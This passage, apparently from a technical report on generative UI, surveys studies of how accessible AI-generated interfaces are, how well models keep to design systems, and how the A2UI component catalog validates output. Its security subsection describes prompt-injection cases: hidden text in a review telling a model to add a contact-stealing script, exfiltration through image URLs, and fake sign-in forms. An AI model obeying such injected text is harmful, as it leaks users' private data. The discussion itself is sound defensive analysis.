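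"No magical prompt" is compatible with Microsoft's results, even though every model did better with more guidance. Microsoft measured an average over many interfaces, which can rise a lot while particular combinations of model and component still fail. With identical instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19%, which fits Ma's description well. The two projects are not fully independent, since Gustafson and Michael Fairchild, who maintains Microsoft's test, contributed to both.

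The result about components is the most useful one for generative UI. A runtime system that mostly produces buttons and short text could do reasonably well with prompting alone. The same prompt might fail often once users start asking for forms with validation, and average results from the first months would not reveal that risk. Ma also said that some of the generated code passed automated tools even though its structure would not work for disabled users, so some of the apparent successes are probably semantic failures that automated checks miss.

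### Ninety websites from coding agents

People who ask a coding agent for a website often accept the result without reading the code, which is known as vibe coding. This makes it the closest of these settings to runtime generation, although the agent may work for much longer. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) generated 90 sites this way for *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*. They used combinations of three agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode), four models and several levels of reasoning effort. The sites belonged to three projects: a course catalog, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. The prompts described features, such as a panel for viewing course material, and left the implementation to the agent.

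A script then used each site as a person would, for example by adding a recipe or checking off an item on the shopping list, and took snapshots along the way. Three automated checkers (axe-core, IBM's tool and QualWeb) examined the snapshots, which included states that appear only after a click.

All 90 sites had violations, including text with too little contrast. The average site had 80 offending elements, with a range from 2 to 425. In 58 sites, at least one control had a faulty name, role or state. In 36, at least one control's accessible name did not match its visible label, and 22 contained something that keyboard users could not operate.

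Other faults depended on the content. Form fields in 27 of the 30 meal planners lacked reliable names or labels, and 25 of the 30 travel journals had inaccessible charts. This is consistent with the PACE finding that results depend on the component.

However, the sites mostly worked. Eighty passed every functional test, and functional correctness was not associated with accessibility. Someone trying such a site with a mouse would have little reason to suspect an accessibility problem.

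#### What the accessibility score measures

Huq and colleagues combine their results into a score from 0 to 100:

```
score = 100 × (1 − (P + B) / 2)

P = elements with a violation / all elements
B = WCAG criteria violated / WCAG criteria the checkers cover
```

The 90 sites averaged 88.33, but the score doesn't measure how much of a site a person can use. Suppose a booking form has 100 elements, the checkers cover 40 criteria, and the only fault is a Confirm button without an accessible name. Then P is 0.01 and B is 0.025, so the form scores 98.25, even though a screen reader user may be unable to find the button that completes the booking. The score is more useful for comparing similar sites than for deciding whether to show one.

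#### Models, effort and luck

The choice of model had a significant effect on the score. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 92.85, DeepSeek V4 Pro 90.20, Qwen 3.8 Max 89.19 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77. In Microsoft's test, GPT models led and an earlier Sonnet was close to the bottom. The two tests used different model versions, tasks and scoring, so neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a model for another product.

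Sites made with high reasoning effort averaged 89.47 and those made with low effort averaged 88.06, a difference that was not significant. That comparison included only 27 sites, so it could have missed a modest effect. The choice of coding agent made no significant difference either.

Judging from the agents' records, extra effort may have been of little use because no baseline agent checked specifically for accessibility. Nearly half of an average run's 79 actions went into verification, such as building the site or trying out its features. In 39 of the 81 runs with visible reasoning, the model mentioned accessibility, but those runs scored only about one point above the average, and the number of mentions had no significant association with the score.

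Huq and colleagues ran 12 combinations of project, agent and model three times each to measure how much results varied by chance. The gap between the best and worst of three runs of the same combination averaged 6.60 points, with a median of 4.61. This variation matters more at runtime than in ordinary development, where a developer can generate three versions and keep the best. At runtime, two users who ask for the same screen may get different ones.

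### What accessibility skills improve and what they break

Huq and colleagues found 3,658 distinct skills on GitHub whose main purpose is web accessibility, and tested two. One is a general audit skill that covers many WCAG criteria. The other covers only contrast and includes three scripts that calculate it. The team edited both so that agents would open them after building the site, without the user asking. They then regenerated 24 of the sites with each skill, keeping the project, agent, model and effort the same.

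| Measure (24 matched sites) | No skill | General skill | Contrast skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with low contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional correctness | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |
| Runs with an accessibility check | 0 | 11 | 19 |
| Tokens per run | 2.84 million | 4.36 million | 4.01 million |

Both skills raised the accessibility score significantly, but no site became free of violations. With the general skill, 19 sites improved and 5 got worse. The average gain of 4.07 points is smaller than the typical gap between the best and worst of three identical runs, so a team that tried the skill on one site could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

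The loss of function is much larger. With the general skill, the average site failed more than 20% of its functional tests, up from about 2.5% before. The meal planners' scores fell most, from 93.06 to 62.50. Huq and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that models write less correct code when they must also follow style or security rules. The functional tests seem sound, because their results matched those of human testers in 126 of 129 cases across nine sites.

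The contrast skill reduced function by only 3.17 points and did about as well on accessibility. It may have been safer because changing a color rarely breaks a feature, while rewriting a form's structure can. Its scripts also gave the agents something definite to do, and 157 of the 166 accessibility checks in those runs used them.

The general skill was less successful at getting agents to check anything. It was meant to make the agent audit the site, but only 11 of its 24 runs included an accessibility check. The model considered accessibility in every run with readable reasoning, so the skill had some influence on the work. An instruction to verify is itself a soft constraint, which an agent may not follow.

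Microsoft's test does not measure whether an interface does everything the prompt asked for, so its pass rates would not show this kind of damage. The 86% could include screens that pass the accessibility checks but have lost a feature. At runtime, the loss would be hard to notice because nobody has an earlier working version to compare.

#### Three blind testers

Huq and colleagues also recruited three blind people to use six of the sites. The six sites formed three pairs, each with one version made without a skill and one made with the general skill. The versions without a skill came from the best-scoring quarter for their project.

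| Project | Elements flagged by checkers (no skill) | Issues reported (no skill) | Issues reported (general skill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course catalog | 6 | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7, 5 | 9, 5, 6 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

All three testers ran into problems on every site. Total reports fell from 38 without the skill to 32 with it. Of the nine comparisons between paired sites, five showed an improvement, three showed no change and one showed a worse result. With so few people and sites, this is only weak evidence that the skill helped the testers.

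The checkers' counts did not predict the testers' difficulties well. The travel journal had the most flagged elements but the fewest reported issues, while testers reported more than three times as many issues with the meal planner. A user filling in a recipe form has to operate many controls in the right order, so one bad label there can matter more than a dozen faults in an itinerary that the user only reads.

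The general skill's higher score is also weak evidence of a benefit to blind users, because most of the gain came from better contrast. The share of elements with low contrast fell by 7.93 percentage points, which the formula halves, so contrast accounts for about 4 of the 4.07 points gained. This figure is approximate because an element can have several violations at once. Better contrast helps people with low vision, but not someone who uses a screen reader and cannot see the text.

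### Why models leave accessibility out

#### Training data

The usual explanation is that models learned from inaccessible code. The accessibility consultancy Intopia, in its article *building accessibility into figma make prototypes*, cites WebAIM's 2026 survey of a million home pages, which found problems on 95.9% of them. Intopia also sees the same mistakes in AI-written code as in its audits of human work, including missing headings, unnamed controls and poor contrast. Ed Summers, GitHub's head of accessibility, made a similar argument at Gustafson's panel and expects models to make errors at roughly the same rate as people.

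Inaccessible training data is a plausible cause of accessibility faults in generated code, but the evidence is circumstantial. None of these sources tested it directly by training models on more accessible code and comparing the results. In *Identifying Accessibility Data Gaps in CodeGen Models*, Gustafson asked GPT-4 for individual components and examined the HTML by hand, a method that can find faults but can't trace them to the training data.

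Other results count against a simple version of the explanation, in which models only copy the average of their training data. Suh and Malek had two models recreate ten real websites and found that the models' code was often more accessible than the human original. The skip links also count against it, since a model that had never learned about them could not add them in response to one general sentence.

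Accessible pages are a small part of the web, which may explain why models write inaccessible ones by default even if they can write accessible ones when prompted. Gustafson's experience is consistent with this. He told the panel that after he corrected AI agents' code by hand and gave them the corrections, they stopped making those mistakes. However, he gave no counts, and a model that has just been given the fix for one fault may not do as well on a new one.

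#### Semantics that nobody sees

Pawar gives a different explanation in *AI-Generated UI Is Inaccessible by Default*. He says most models optimize for visual output and produce almost no information for the accessibility tree, the off-screen structure that assistive technology reads. He describes a generated sidebar with smooth animations whose main element has no specific role, no name and no keyboard focus.

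If the people or programs that judge a model's work look only at appearance and function, nothing pushes the model to get names and roles right. The 90 websites partly support this. They looked finished and worked, but the agents that verified them at length never ran an accessibility check. Faults with names, roles and states were the second most common kind in that study, after contrast.

But "almost none" is too strong as a general description. In Microsoft's test, only 1.1% of unguided samples contained a button without a name. Invisibility also can't explain low contrast, the most common failure, because sighted people can see it on the screen. Reviewers may overlook it because pale gray secondary text looks elegant to people who can read it.

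Huq and colleagues suggest that contrast failures are so numerous because many elements reuse a poor color chosen early in the code. The same colors failed repeatedly in captions, navigation tabs and buttons, which points to a shared color rather than many separate mistakes. If so, correcting one value could repair dozens of elements.

#### Repairs that add new faults

Asking for accessibility can cause violations. In several runs with the general skill, agents added an `aria-label`, which replaces a control's accessible name, but left out the control's visible text. This violates criterion 2.5.3 (level A), which requires the accessible name to contain that text.

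For example, the brand button in one of the baseline course catalogs displayed the name "Epoch" with a tagline, but its accessible name was "Go to course catalog." This is arguably an improvement for screen reader users, because it explains what the button does. But if someone who operates the computer by voice says "click Epoch", the software may find no control with that name.

Of the three explanations, this has the most direct support, since researchers can see the added attributes in the code. Huq and colleagues note that Suh and Malek had already found that models asked for accessible code wrote more ARIA and made more mistakes with it. Microsoft's results show the same pattern on a small scale. With the one-sentence instruction, the share of samples with an ARIA attribute on an element that does not support it rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. A few samples now also hid elements from screen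 readers but left them reachable by keyboard, so a screen reader user could land on a control and hear nothing.

The effect is real but small compared with the improvements from the same sentence, so it is a reason to word the instructions carefully, not to omit them. Microsoft's basic instructions include the warning "No ARIA is better than bad ARIA" and require the accessible name to contain the visible label. The label rule is also easy to check before display, because a program only has to compare two pieces of text.

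## Do models keep to a design system they are given?

Following design rules is a separate test. A model usually has to get a company's own rules from the prompt, and the patterns it learned from other websites may conflict with them.

Even published design rules are often unfamiliar to models. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,316 multiple-choice questions drawn from the official guidelines of eight phone design languages, the rules that give a phone maker's apps a consistent look. Leading models got 91% to 99% right for Google's well-documented Material 3 Expressive, but 14% to 32% for Honor's MagicOS 11, about which the company publishes little. Guessing would score about 19% across the whole test. Before it is given a company's private design system, a model would presumably score close to guessing on questions about it.

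Supplying the rules doesn't fully close this gap. The same team gave a model a short card of each maker's public rules and had it build pages in that style. Two model judges scored each page only on what its card stated, and 20% of 223 pages fell below the required 6 out of 10. Every iOS and Material page passed, but 43% of the MagicOS pages failed.

These scores are rough. When leading models rebuilt real phone screens, the judges found 1.6 to 2.1 violations per page, but they also found 1.7 per page in the makers' own screenshots. Either the judges make mistakes or the makers don't follow their own guidelines closely.

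### Rules and taste

Some design qualities are a matter of degree. For *AUV-BENCH*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had professional designers rate web interfaces from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including color, typography and layout. An average of 3.6 for color is useful for comparing two pages, but it doesn't identify a broken rule. A page either follows a rule such as "every color is an approved token" or breaks it, and it can look good or bad in either case.

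### Changing the look

Leviathan and colleagues tested whether their whole-page system could follow a house style. They replaced the short "Style" section of the prompt with longer versions, called "Classic" and "Wizard Green", which specified colors, fonts and other details. They observed that the pages followed these styles and that the model adapted the generated images and icons to match.

The evidence is a set of screenshots, and the paper's main text gives no measurement of adherence. Screenshots can show that a page is green, but not that every green on it is the specified one. Measuring adherence would mean running a check like the earlier color rule on several hundred pages and reporting how many had no violations.

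Atlassian, which makes workplace software, had a similar result with DESIGN.md, a file format that Google created for its design tool Stitch. The file lists design tokens and explains in prose how to use them. With Atlassian's file in the prompt, a design tool produced dashboards that looked recognizably like Atlassian products, with the expected colors, spacing and type.

The file worked less well in an existing codebase, where agents tended to re-create Atlassian's components instead of importing them. An imported button brings its tokens with it, but a re-created one misses later updates, as does a color typed as a raw code. *DesignEvo* (2026) calls such inconsistencies "implementation drift" but cautions that an inconsistency isn't always a mistake.

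Part of the problem is the size of the guidance. Atlassian has about 2.5 MB of it for agents, but cut it to 80 KB for a file that goes into the prompt whole, dropping much of the advice on using its 50-odd components. With a server that lets agents look up one component at a time, building a log-in screen took 3.75 million tokens on average, against 7.21 million with the file. Atlassian doesn't consider these results conclusive, and they measure cost and time rather than adherence to the design system. Both setups took at least five minutes, far too long for a screen that a user is waiting for.

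Many other companies' files also lack component tokens. *DesignSpecs* (2026) found color tokens in 99.5% of about 17,000 distinct DESIGN.md files, but component tokens in only 45.3%. Some of the files without component tokens describe components in prose, which a model can read but a program can't easily check.

Some design intent is never written into a design file. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUIDE* that approved components can still form a screen that doesn't fit the rest of the app, and that designers of a generative UI see only samples of what users will get. Their tool lets designers correct sample screens and uses the corrections to revise the prompt and a scoring model. In blind ratings, 12 practitioners significantly preferred the results to those of a baseline that used example screens and a design file written by a model. The ratings measured preference rather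 than compliance, but they suggest that the file had missed things the designers cared about.

### Choosing the right components

The most detailed measurement of component use comes from ordinary development, not runtime generation. *TaoD2C-Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 421 production designs from Alibaba's commercial platforms. For each design, the models received an image, layer data and documentation for the component library they had to use. The researchers then compared the models' code with requirements that frontend engineers had marked on each design.

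In a second test, the models also received those requirements. This separates the ability to work out which rule applies to an element from the ability to implement it in code. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses something required or adds something wrong.

| What the code had to get right | Library documentation only | Engineers' requirements added |
| --- | --- | --- |
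| Component type | 57 | 76 |
| Component properties | 37 | 61 |
| Grouping | 53 | 60 |
| Alignment | 23 | 41 |
| Position | 32 | 54 |

One weak model lowers these averages, but even the best model scored only 63 on component type in the first test. The documentation listed the available components, but the models often failed to choose the right one for a particular part of the design or to set it up correctly. When the requirements were spelled out, every model improved on every measure, but the alignment score was still only 41.

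The pages looked almost equally close to the designs in both tests, so a reviewer looking at screenshots would have missed most of the improvement. Suppose a row is meant to keep a price at its left end and a Buy button at its right end, but the model puts a fixed gap of 180 pixels between them. The row looks right at the width of the original design, but on a wider phone the button stops short of the edge.

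A runtime system has no engineer to mark up each screen, so the first column is probably the closer comparison. But these models had to match an existing design, while a runtime model can choose a simpler layout, so the column can't be used to forecast runtime results.

### Putting components in the right place

In *SchemaGUI*, Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested layout separately, using a fixed set of building commands. Their benchmark covers six kinds of interface: a calculator, a login form, a music player, a document editor, an image editor and an information card. Each has a template with adjustable settings, such as window size, required components, component text and spacing.

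A program picks a combination of settings and uses it to generate a written request and a reference answer. The request lists the required components, the layout conditions and the commands the model may use. The reference answer, which is hidden from the model, gives the exact position, size and text of every component. The model has to reply with a list of commands such as `add_button`, each with its own position, size and text. A list that doesn't fit the schema, for example because an argument is missing, scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the average of five comparisons with the reference answer.

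| Comparison | What it covers | Qwen3.5-27B, English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component F1 | Types and numbers of components | 99.6 |
| Text Match | Exact labels and values | 88.2 |
| Spatial Order | Order from top to bottom and left to right | 85.3 |
| Geometry | Positions and sizes | 77.4 |
| Layout Harmony | Alignment, spacing and proportions | 75.0 |

Qwen3.5-27B had the highest overall score of the five models. The others were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Coder-30B and two smaller Qwen3.5 models. All five are open, and none is among today's strongest.

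Geometry is calculated as follows:

```
d = (|Δx| + |Δy| + |Δwidth| + |Δheight|) / (window width + window height)

Geometry = (1 − average d) × (1 − share of components newly outside the window)
                           × (1 − share of same-type pairs newly overlapping)
```

For example, in a window 400 pixels wide and 600 high, a button that is 50 pixels too high up and 60 pixels too narrow has a d of 110 / 1,000, or 0.11. If every component is off by that much, Geometry is 0.89. If one component in five also sticks out of the window, Geometry drops to 0.89 × 0.8, or about 0.71. A missing required component counts as d = 1.

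Control was weakest in dense grids. Across all the models and both test languages, English and Chinese, login forms averaged 90.3 and calculators 62.1. In one failed calculator, many of the right buttons were present, but the grid collapsed into a long strip that ran far outside the window. The largest Qwen3.5 model produced valid command lists 99.6% of the time, up from 91.6% for the smallest, but its Geometry score was still only 75.3, up from 67.1. Letting the models reason before answering lowered scores, by about 10 points in English and 12 in Chinese for the largest model.

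A low score doesn't always mean the model broke a rule. The request doesn't give every coordinate, so a model can lose points for a tidy, usable calculator that differs from the hidden reference. The benchmark also leaves out colors, fonts and contrast. Its clearest lesson for generative UI is that a model can output a valid list of approved components and still produce an unusable screen.

### Thirty rules at once

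A screen has to satisfy the whole design system, and models follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the evidence. In IFScale, a 2025 benchmark, models wrote a business report that had to include up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them, and most of the errors were omissions.

A hard constraint depends on how often a model follows all the rules at once, and that rate is much lower than the rate for individual rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested up to ten instructions at a time. Kutomanov reports that with ten instructions, a program found that 21% of answers met all of them, while a model judge put the share at 66%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested from 10 to 160 rules, all checked by a program. By 80 rules, nearly every answer from each of its five models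 broke at least one, however the prompt presented the rules.

Rules and tasks can also interfere with each other. In another experiment that Kutomanov describes, models followed formatting rules 2% to 21% less often when they had a second task to do. One model's accuracy on arithmetic problems also fell from 93% to 27% when it had formatting rules to follow. Similarly, websites in Huq and colleagues' study lost function after agents received an accessibility skill.

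Simple arithmetic shows why high compliance on each rule isn't enough. If a model keeps each of n independent rules on a share p of screens, it keeps all of them on p^n:

```
0.98^30 ≈ 0.55
0.99^30 ≈ 0.74
```

With 98% compliance on each of 30 rules, about 55% of screens meet all 30. For 95% of screens to meet them all, compliance on each rule would have to be about 99.83%.

How good 98% is depends on whether it is a share of color declarations or of pages. A color rule applies to every color declaration on a page. If a model gets 98% of declarations right and each page has 40 of them, only about 45% of pages will follow the rule.

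The 55% estimate assumes that a screen that breaks one rule is no more or less likely to break another. Real failures probably cluster, since one badly chosen color or a homemade button can break several rules at once. If all the failures fell on the same screens, 98% of screens would meet all 30 rules. If no screen broke more than one rule, 60% of screens (30 × 2%) would break one, and only 40% would meet them all.

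The range assumes that compliance stays at 98% with all 30 rules in the prompt. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), however, Llama-70B, an old model, followed 88% of instructions when it had two and 66% when it had ten. Multiplying the 88% rate across ten instructions predicts that 28% of answers would follow all ten, but the 66% rate gives less than 2%. Kutomanov saw the same decline with unrelated rules, each replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, also an old model, could follow only about 37 of them at 95% accuracy. A company therefore has to test its rules together, in the prompt it will use.

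Conflicts like the one between brand orange and the contrast rule also seem common. *DesignSpecs* found that 43.2% of the DESIGN.md files with component tokens had at least one component whose contrast between text and background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum for normal-sized text.

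## What does a fixed component catalog guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A fixed component catalog enforces some rules by removing the model's choice. If the model can only use the company's button, it doesn't choose the button's color and so can't get it wrong, however many other rules it has to follow. The model still writes the text and chooses and arranges the components.

A2UI's published specification shows where that division falls. The *Roadmap* lists version 1.0 as current, 0.9.1 and 0.9 as previous, and 0.8 as deprecated, with no candidate for the next version. Older pages still call 1.0 a release candidate, which it was until November 2026. Many apps will keep using 0.9 for a while. *Generative UI (A2UI)*, a guide to Genkit, Google's framework for building AI applications, lists 0.9 as the default in three of Genkit's four programming languages, and Motwani notes that the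 Android renderer was still on 0.9.1 when 1.0 came out.

### From data to screen

The app and the agent first agree on a catalog. This is a document in JSON, a text format for structured data, that describes each component and function and can include instructions for the model. Each component has a schema that specifies its properties, their allowed values and which properties the model must supply. The agent's software puts this information into the prompt.

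The model then describes a screen as a flat list of components. Each has an identifier, and containers refer to their contents by identifier. This message, with the catalog's long identifier shortened to "basic", asks for a text field with a send button that shows only an icon:

```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "createSurface": {
    "surfaceId": "contact",
    "catalogId": "basic",
    "components": [
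      {"id": "root", "component": "Column", "children": ["msg", "send"]},
      {"id": "msg", "component": "TextField", "label": "Message",
       "value": {"@path": "/message"}},
      {"id": "send", "component": "Button", "child": "pic",
       "action": {"event": {"name": "send_message"}}},
      {"id": "pic", "component": "Icon", "name": "send"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The specification, A2UI (2025), provides for four kinds of check on such a message:

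| What the software checks | An error it would find |
| --- | --- |
| The message has exactly one known type | One message both creates a screen and deletes it |
| Each component fits its schema | A button has the style "danger", which the catalog doesn't list |
| Each reference leads to a component | A card's content is "map1", but nothing has that identifier |
| Each component is in a permitted place | A menu item is outside a menu |

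The placement check is new in version 1.0. A catalog can list the permitted parents and children of a component, and the renderer (the part of the app that draws the screen) compares those lists with the actual arrangement. It reports a misplaced component as `UNALLOWED_PARENT` or `UNALLOWED_CHILD`, and a schema error as `VALIDATION_FAILED`. Each error includes its location and a one-sentence explanation, which the agent can pass back to the model. If the message is valid, the renderer matches each component to the app's own code and draws it.

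The reference check covers a property only if the catalog's author has declared it as a component reference. If the author declares it as ordinary text, the validator treats a value like "map1" as text and never looks for the component. During streaming, a missing component isn't an error, because the model may not have written it yet. The renderer shows a placeholder in the meantime.

How strictly Genkit enforces the schema also depends on its settings. By default, Genkit logs an invalid block and drops it, so the user gets the text of the answer without the screen. Under a strict setting, an invalid block makes the whole response fail. Turning validation off lets some or all faults through, depending on the language, so the schema becomes largely a soft constraint.

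In Genkit's JavaScript, Go and Python packages, a developer making a custom catalog describes a component's properties in a line of text such as "title: string (required)". According to Genkit's guide, this line is guidance for the model rather than a strict schema, and validation covers component names, structure and references. "Required" is therefore only an instruction to the model unless the app's renderer checks the property. The Dart package uses real schemas.

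### What the security guarantee covers

Under A2UI's *Catalogs*, an agent sends component types and properties, never HTML, CSS or scripts. Suppose a model reads a restaurant review with hidden text telling it to add a script that copies the user's contacts. A model that writes the whole page can include that script, and the browser may run it, but a model using A2UI has no way to send it.

The catalog also lists functions. The basic catalog has 14, which do things like format a date or open a web address. If an agent directly asks the app to run a function that isn't in the catalog, the app must refuse with the code `INVALID_FUNCTION_CALL`. It must also refuse if the function is listed but the catalog doesn't allow agents to call it. By default, agents aren't allowed to call a function. The function that opens a web address runs only after the user clicks or taps something.

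The app handles function names inside a screen differently. If a button refers to a function the app doesn't have, the app treats it as belonging to the agent's server and forwards the request. The server then has to reject unknown names, so the protection depends on the server's list of functions instead of the app's.

An attacker can also misuse approved parts. Genkit warns that validation "checks structure, not values" and advises developers to treat every generated screen as untrusted. For instance, an image's address can be any text, so injected instructions could get the model to put private information into the address of an image on the attacker's server. The app would then send that information when it fetched the image. Genkit recommends limiting which servers an app may load images from.

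The ban on code also depends on the renderer. Text components accept Markdown, which a web app converts to HTML, and an unsafe converter could let a script through. Developers can also register components that show older web content in a frame, and under A2UI they are responsible for securing those components.

A catalog also doesn't prevent deception. A card reading "Your session has expired", with a masked text field and a Sign in button, uses only approved components. One critic quoted in InfoQ's *Google Releases A2UI v0.9* (2026) expects "UI impersonation attacks" from generated interfaces. A catalog could make these attacks more convincing, because the fake form would look like the app's real ones.

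### Constrained decoding

Validation finds an error after the model has made it. Constrained decoding prevents the error while the model is writing. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to text that fits the schema. It masks all the others by setting their probability to zero, then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

```
new p(token) = p(token) / (sum of p over all permitted tokens)   if permitted
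             = 0                                                 otherwise
```

Suppose a model is writing a Delete account button and has reached the button's style. The basic catalog permits three styles: default, primary and borderless. If each style is one token, the probabilities might change like this:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| danger | 50% | 0% |
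| primary | 30% | 60% |
| default | 15% | 30% |
| borderless | 5% | 10% |

The output is certain to be valid, but deleting the account will now probably be the most prominent action on the screen. The output doesn't show that the model would otherwise have chosen a style that doesn't exist. Validation would have rejected "danger" with an error message giving the reason, and the model could then have chosen the default style and added a warning, though this would have taken another call to the model.

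Constrained decoding also can enforce only rules that the masking program can apply as the model generates text. These usually include types, required properties and fixed lists of values. A2UI's placement rules are harder to enforce because they depend on how the components fit together, and the model may name a child several lines before describing it. Output cut off by a length limit is incomplete, even if every token was permitted.

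Constrained decoding systems have also differed in how many schemas they support. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them on about 10,000 real schemas, and the best supported about twice as many as the worst. These systems have probably improved since, but a company still has to test its own catalog with the system it plans to use.

A2UI doesn't depend on constrained decoding. Version 0.9 put the schema in the prompt, and *A2UI v0.9* (Baranwal and Tarbert, 2026) says that agents therefore no longer need "structured output", meaning features that force a model's output to fit a schema. Baranwal and Tarbert write for CopilotKit, which helped design A2UI, so they are not neutral. Genkit reports that models still occasionally write a block that doesn't compile. The most common mistake is to put a label where a component's identifier belongs.

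Producing valid output is the easier part of generating an interface. In layout tests by Dong and colleagues, the largest Qwen3.5 model almost always wrote valid commands but was much less accurate at placing components. Constrained decoding could have improved only the validity of the commands.

### A button with only an icon

The send button in the message above passes all four checks, even though the message doesn't give it an accessible name. In A2UI's draft of the 1.0 basic catalog, a button must have a child and an action, and the child may be an icon. A description in the draft advises the model to use an icon alone only if the requirements explicitly call for one, but no program enforces this. According to A2UI, accessibility attributes are optional on every component in the released format.

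What a screen reader user hears depends on the renderer. A2UI requires renderers to work out a default name from visible text, but this button has no visible text. In the web setup Genkit describes, the icon is the word "send" in a font that displays it as a picture. If the renderer leaves that word exposed to screen readers, they may announce "send, button". The icon with three vertical dots would give the much less helpful "more vert, button". If the renderer hides the word, the user hears only "button", and the screen fails WCAG criterion 4.1.2.

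The schema can't easily prevent this. The button and its icon are separate items in the list, and the button's schema covers only the identifier "pic", which could belong to an icon or a piece of text. A2UI's specification acknowledges that, more generally, JSON Schema can't determine which properties of an arbitrary component are visible labels, and therefore leaves accessibility to renderers and to linters, programs that inspect the catalogs themselves.

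#### Making the label required

Google Cloud documents a stricter catalog based on Material, Google's design system. Its `MaterialIconButton` requires an `ariaLabel` property, which sets the accessible name, so a message without that property is invalid. But the catalog also has a `MaterialButton` with an "icon" style, whose visible label and `ariaLabel` are both optional, so a model can still use it to make an icon button with no accessible name.

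A company could remove the "icon" style from its own catalog. In version 1.0, it could also allow only text inside ordinary buttons, so the renderer would reject an icon there as `UNALLOWED_CHILD`. The model would then have to use the icon button and supply a label.

If the model labels a button "button", the label satisfies the schema, but a screen reader announces "button, button". The label also fits the description in A2UI's version 0.9 schema, "typically 1 to 3 words". A company could ban the word, but "icon" or "click here" would still pass.

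A required label can also be empty. A2UI lets a property refer to a place in the screen's data instead of containing the text. If that place has no value at render time, the renderer uses an empty string. The company could require at least one character of literal text, but then the model could no longer fill labels from data, which it may need to do for a list of search results.

The strictest option is a fixed list of labels, such as "Send message", "Delete message" and "Close". The list prevents the model from using "button" as a label, but the model can still put "Delete message" on the send button.

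| Catalog's rule | What the model supplies | Result | What the accepted button certainly has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label optional | Nothing | Accepted | The role, keyboard behavior and style that the developer built |
| Label required | Nothing | Rejected | |
| Label required | "button" | Accepted | The above, and a label property |
| Label from a fixed list | "Delete message" | Accepted | The above, and a phrase that a person approved |

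None of these rules ensures that the label describes the button's action. For the basic catalog, a company could reduce mismatches by combining the label and action in one component. With a `SendMessageButton` that has both built in, the model would only choose where to put it. That works for common actions, but somebody has to build a component for each one.

#### When the attributes cause harm

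Adding accessibility attributes doesn't always make a screen more accessible. A2UI's specification gives an example of a button with the visible title "Submit" and the accessibility label "Send Form", and requires assistive technology to announce "Send Form". Like the "Epoch" button in the course catalog, this button breaks WCAG criterion 2.5.3 because its accessible name leaves out the visible text.

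The attributes also include `hidden`, which removes a component from the accessibility tree. The schema accepts it on any component, including a button that sighted users can see and press. A renderer that follows the specification would hide that button from screen readers, so a valid message can make a correctly built component unusable for people who rely on them. A catalog linter wouldn't find this because the fault is in the message.

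### Good parts, faulty screens

A screen may be inaccessible even if every component is accessible and every label is accurate. Elastic's *Accessibility guidelines* say that the company aims for its components to meet WCAG 2.1, but that accessibility also depends on how developers combine them. The guidelines mention headings, landmarks (the marked regions of a page), page titles and focus management. In a catalog system, the model makes many of these decisions.

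The contact form in A2UI's own specification places the text "First Name" above a field already labeled "First Name", so a screen reader user may hear the words twice. The form also offers three options for a preferred contact method. Their heading is a separate piece of text, and the group itself has no label, which the catalog permits. Sighted users can see the heading, but a screen reader user who tabs straight to the options may hear only "Email". This arguably fails criterion 1.3.1 (level A), which requires relationships visible on the screen to exist in the code or text too.

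#### Headings

In version 0.9, a text component has a style property with values such as `h1` and `h2`. According to Genkit, version 1.0 drops these values, and the model instead writes headings in Markdown inside the text, as in "## Weather in Tokyo". The schema defines this text only as a string, so a program that checks headings now has to parse the Markdown as well as follow the order of the components.

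A generated screen also has to fit what surrounds it. A card that starts with a top-level heading might be fine alone but confusing in the middle of a chat that already has its own headings. WCAG doesn't forbid skipped heading levels outright, but they make a page harder to navigate for people who jump from heading to heading.

#### Reading order

The basic catalog has no table. Under its draft, the model should build a grid by putting columns inside a row. Suppose a user asks to compare three phones, and the model makes one column for names, one for prices and one for battery life. Sighted users can read across the columns. A screen reader normally follows the order of the components, so it reads three names, then three prices, then three battery lives, and the user has to work out from memory which price belongs to which phone.

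One column per phone would be better because it would keep each phone's details together. Both arrangements are valid and could look the same in a screenshot. A real table component, which Google Cloud's Material catalog has, would solve the problem more fully by letting users move between cells and hear the headers.

#### Duplicate labels

A2UI can create one copy of a component for each item in a list. For five restaurants, the model might describe a single card with a Book button, and the app would make five cards. A screen reader's list of buttons would then contain "Book" five times.

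The model can avoid this by combining fixed text with data in the accessible name, such as "Book" followed by the restaurant's name. Voice control would still work because the accessible name would contain the visible word. But the schema doesn't require the model to do this, and five identical buttons may still meet WCAG if the surrounding text makes their purpose clear.

#### Focus after an update

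Genkit's Dart package offers two ways to update a screen. In its weather example, the model can send just the new temperature, or it can render the whole card again, which deletes the old card and creates another.

The two kinds of update may look the same to sighted mouse users, but they can differ for a keyboard user who has just pressed the card's Refresh button. The button keeps keyboard focus if only the temperature changes, but if the model replaces the card, that button no longer exists, and the user may have to start again from the top of the page unless the app moves focus somewhere sensible. A2UI's accessibility attributes don't control focus, so the app's developer has to plan for both kinds of update.

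#### Announcements during streaming

A screen reader doesn't automatically announce new content that appears away from the user's current position. A2UI's `live` attribute controls this and can be set to `off`, `polite` (wait for a pause) or `assertive` (interrupt). The schema accepts any of these values on any component.

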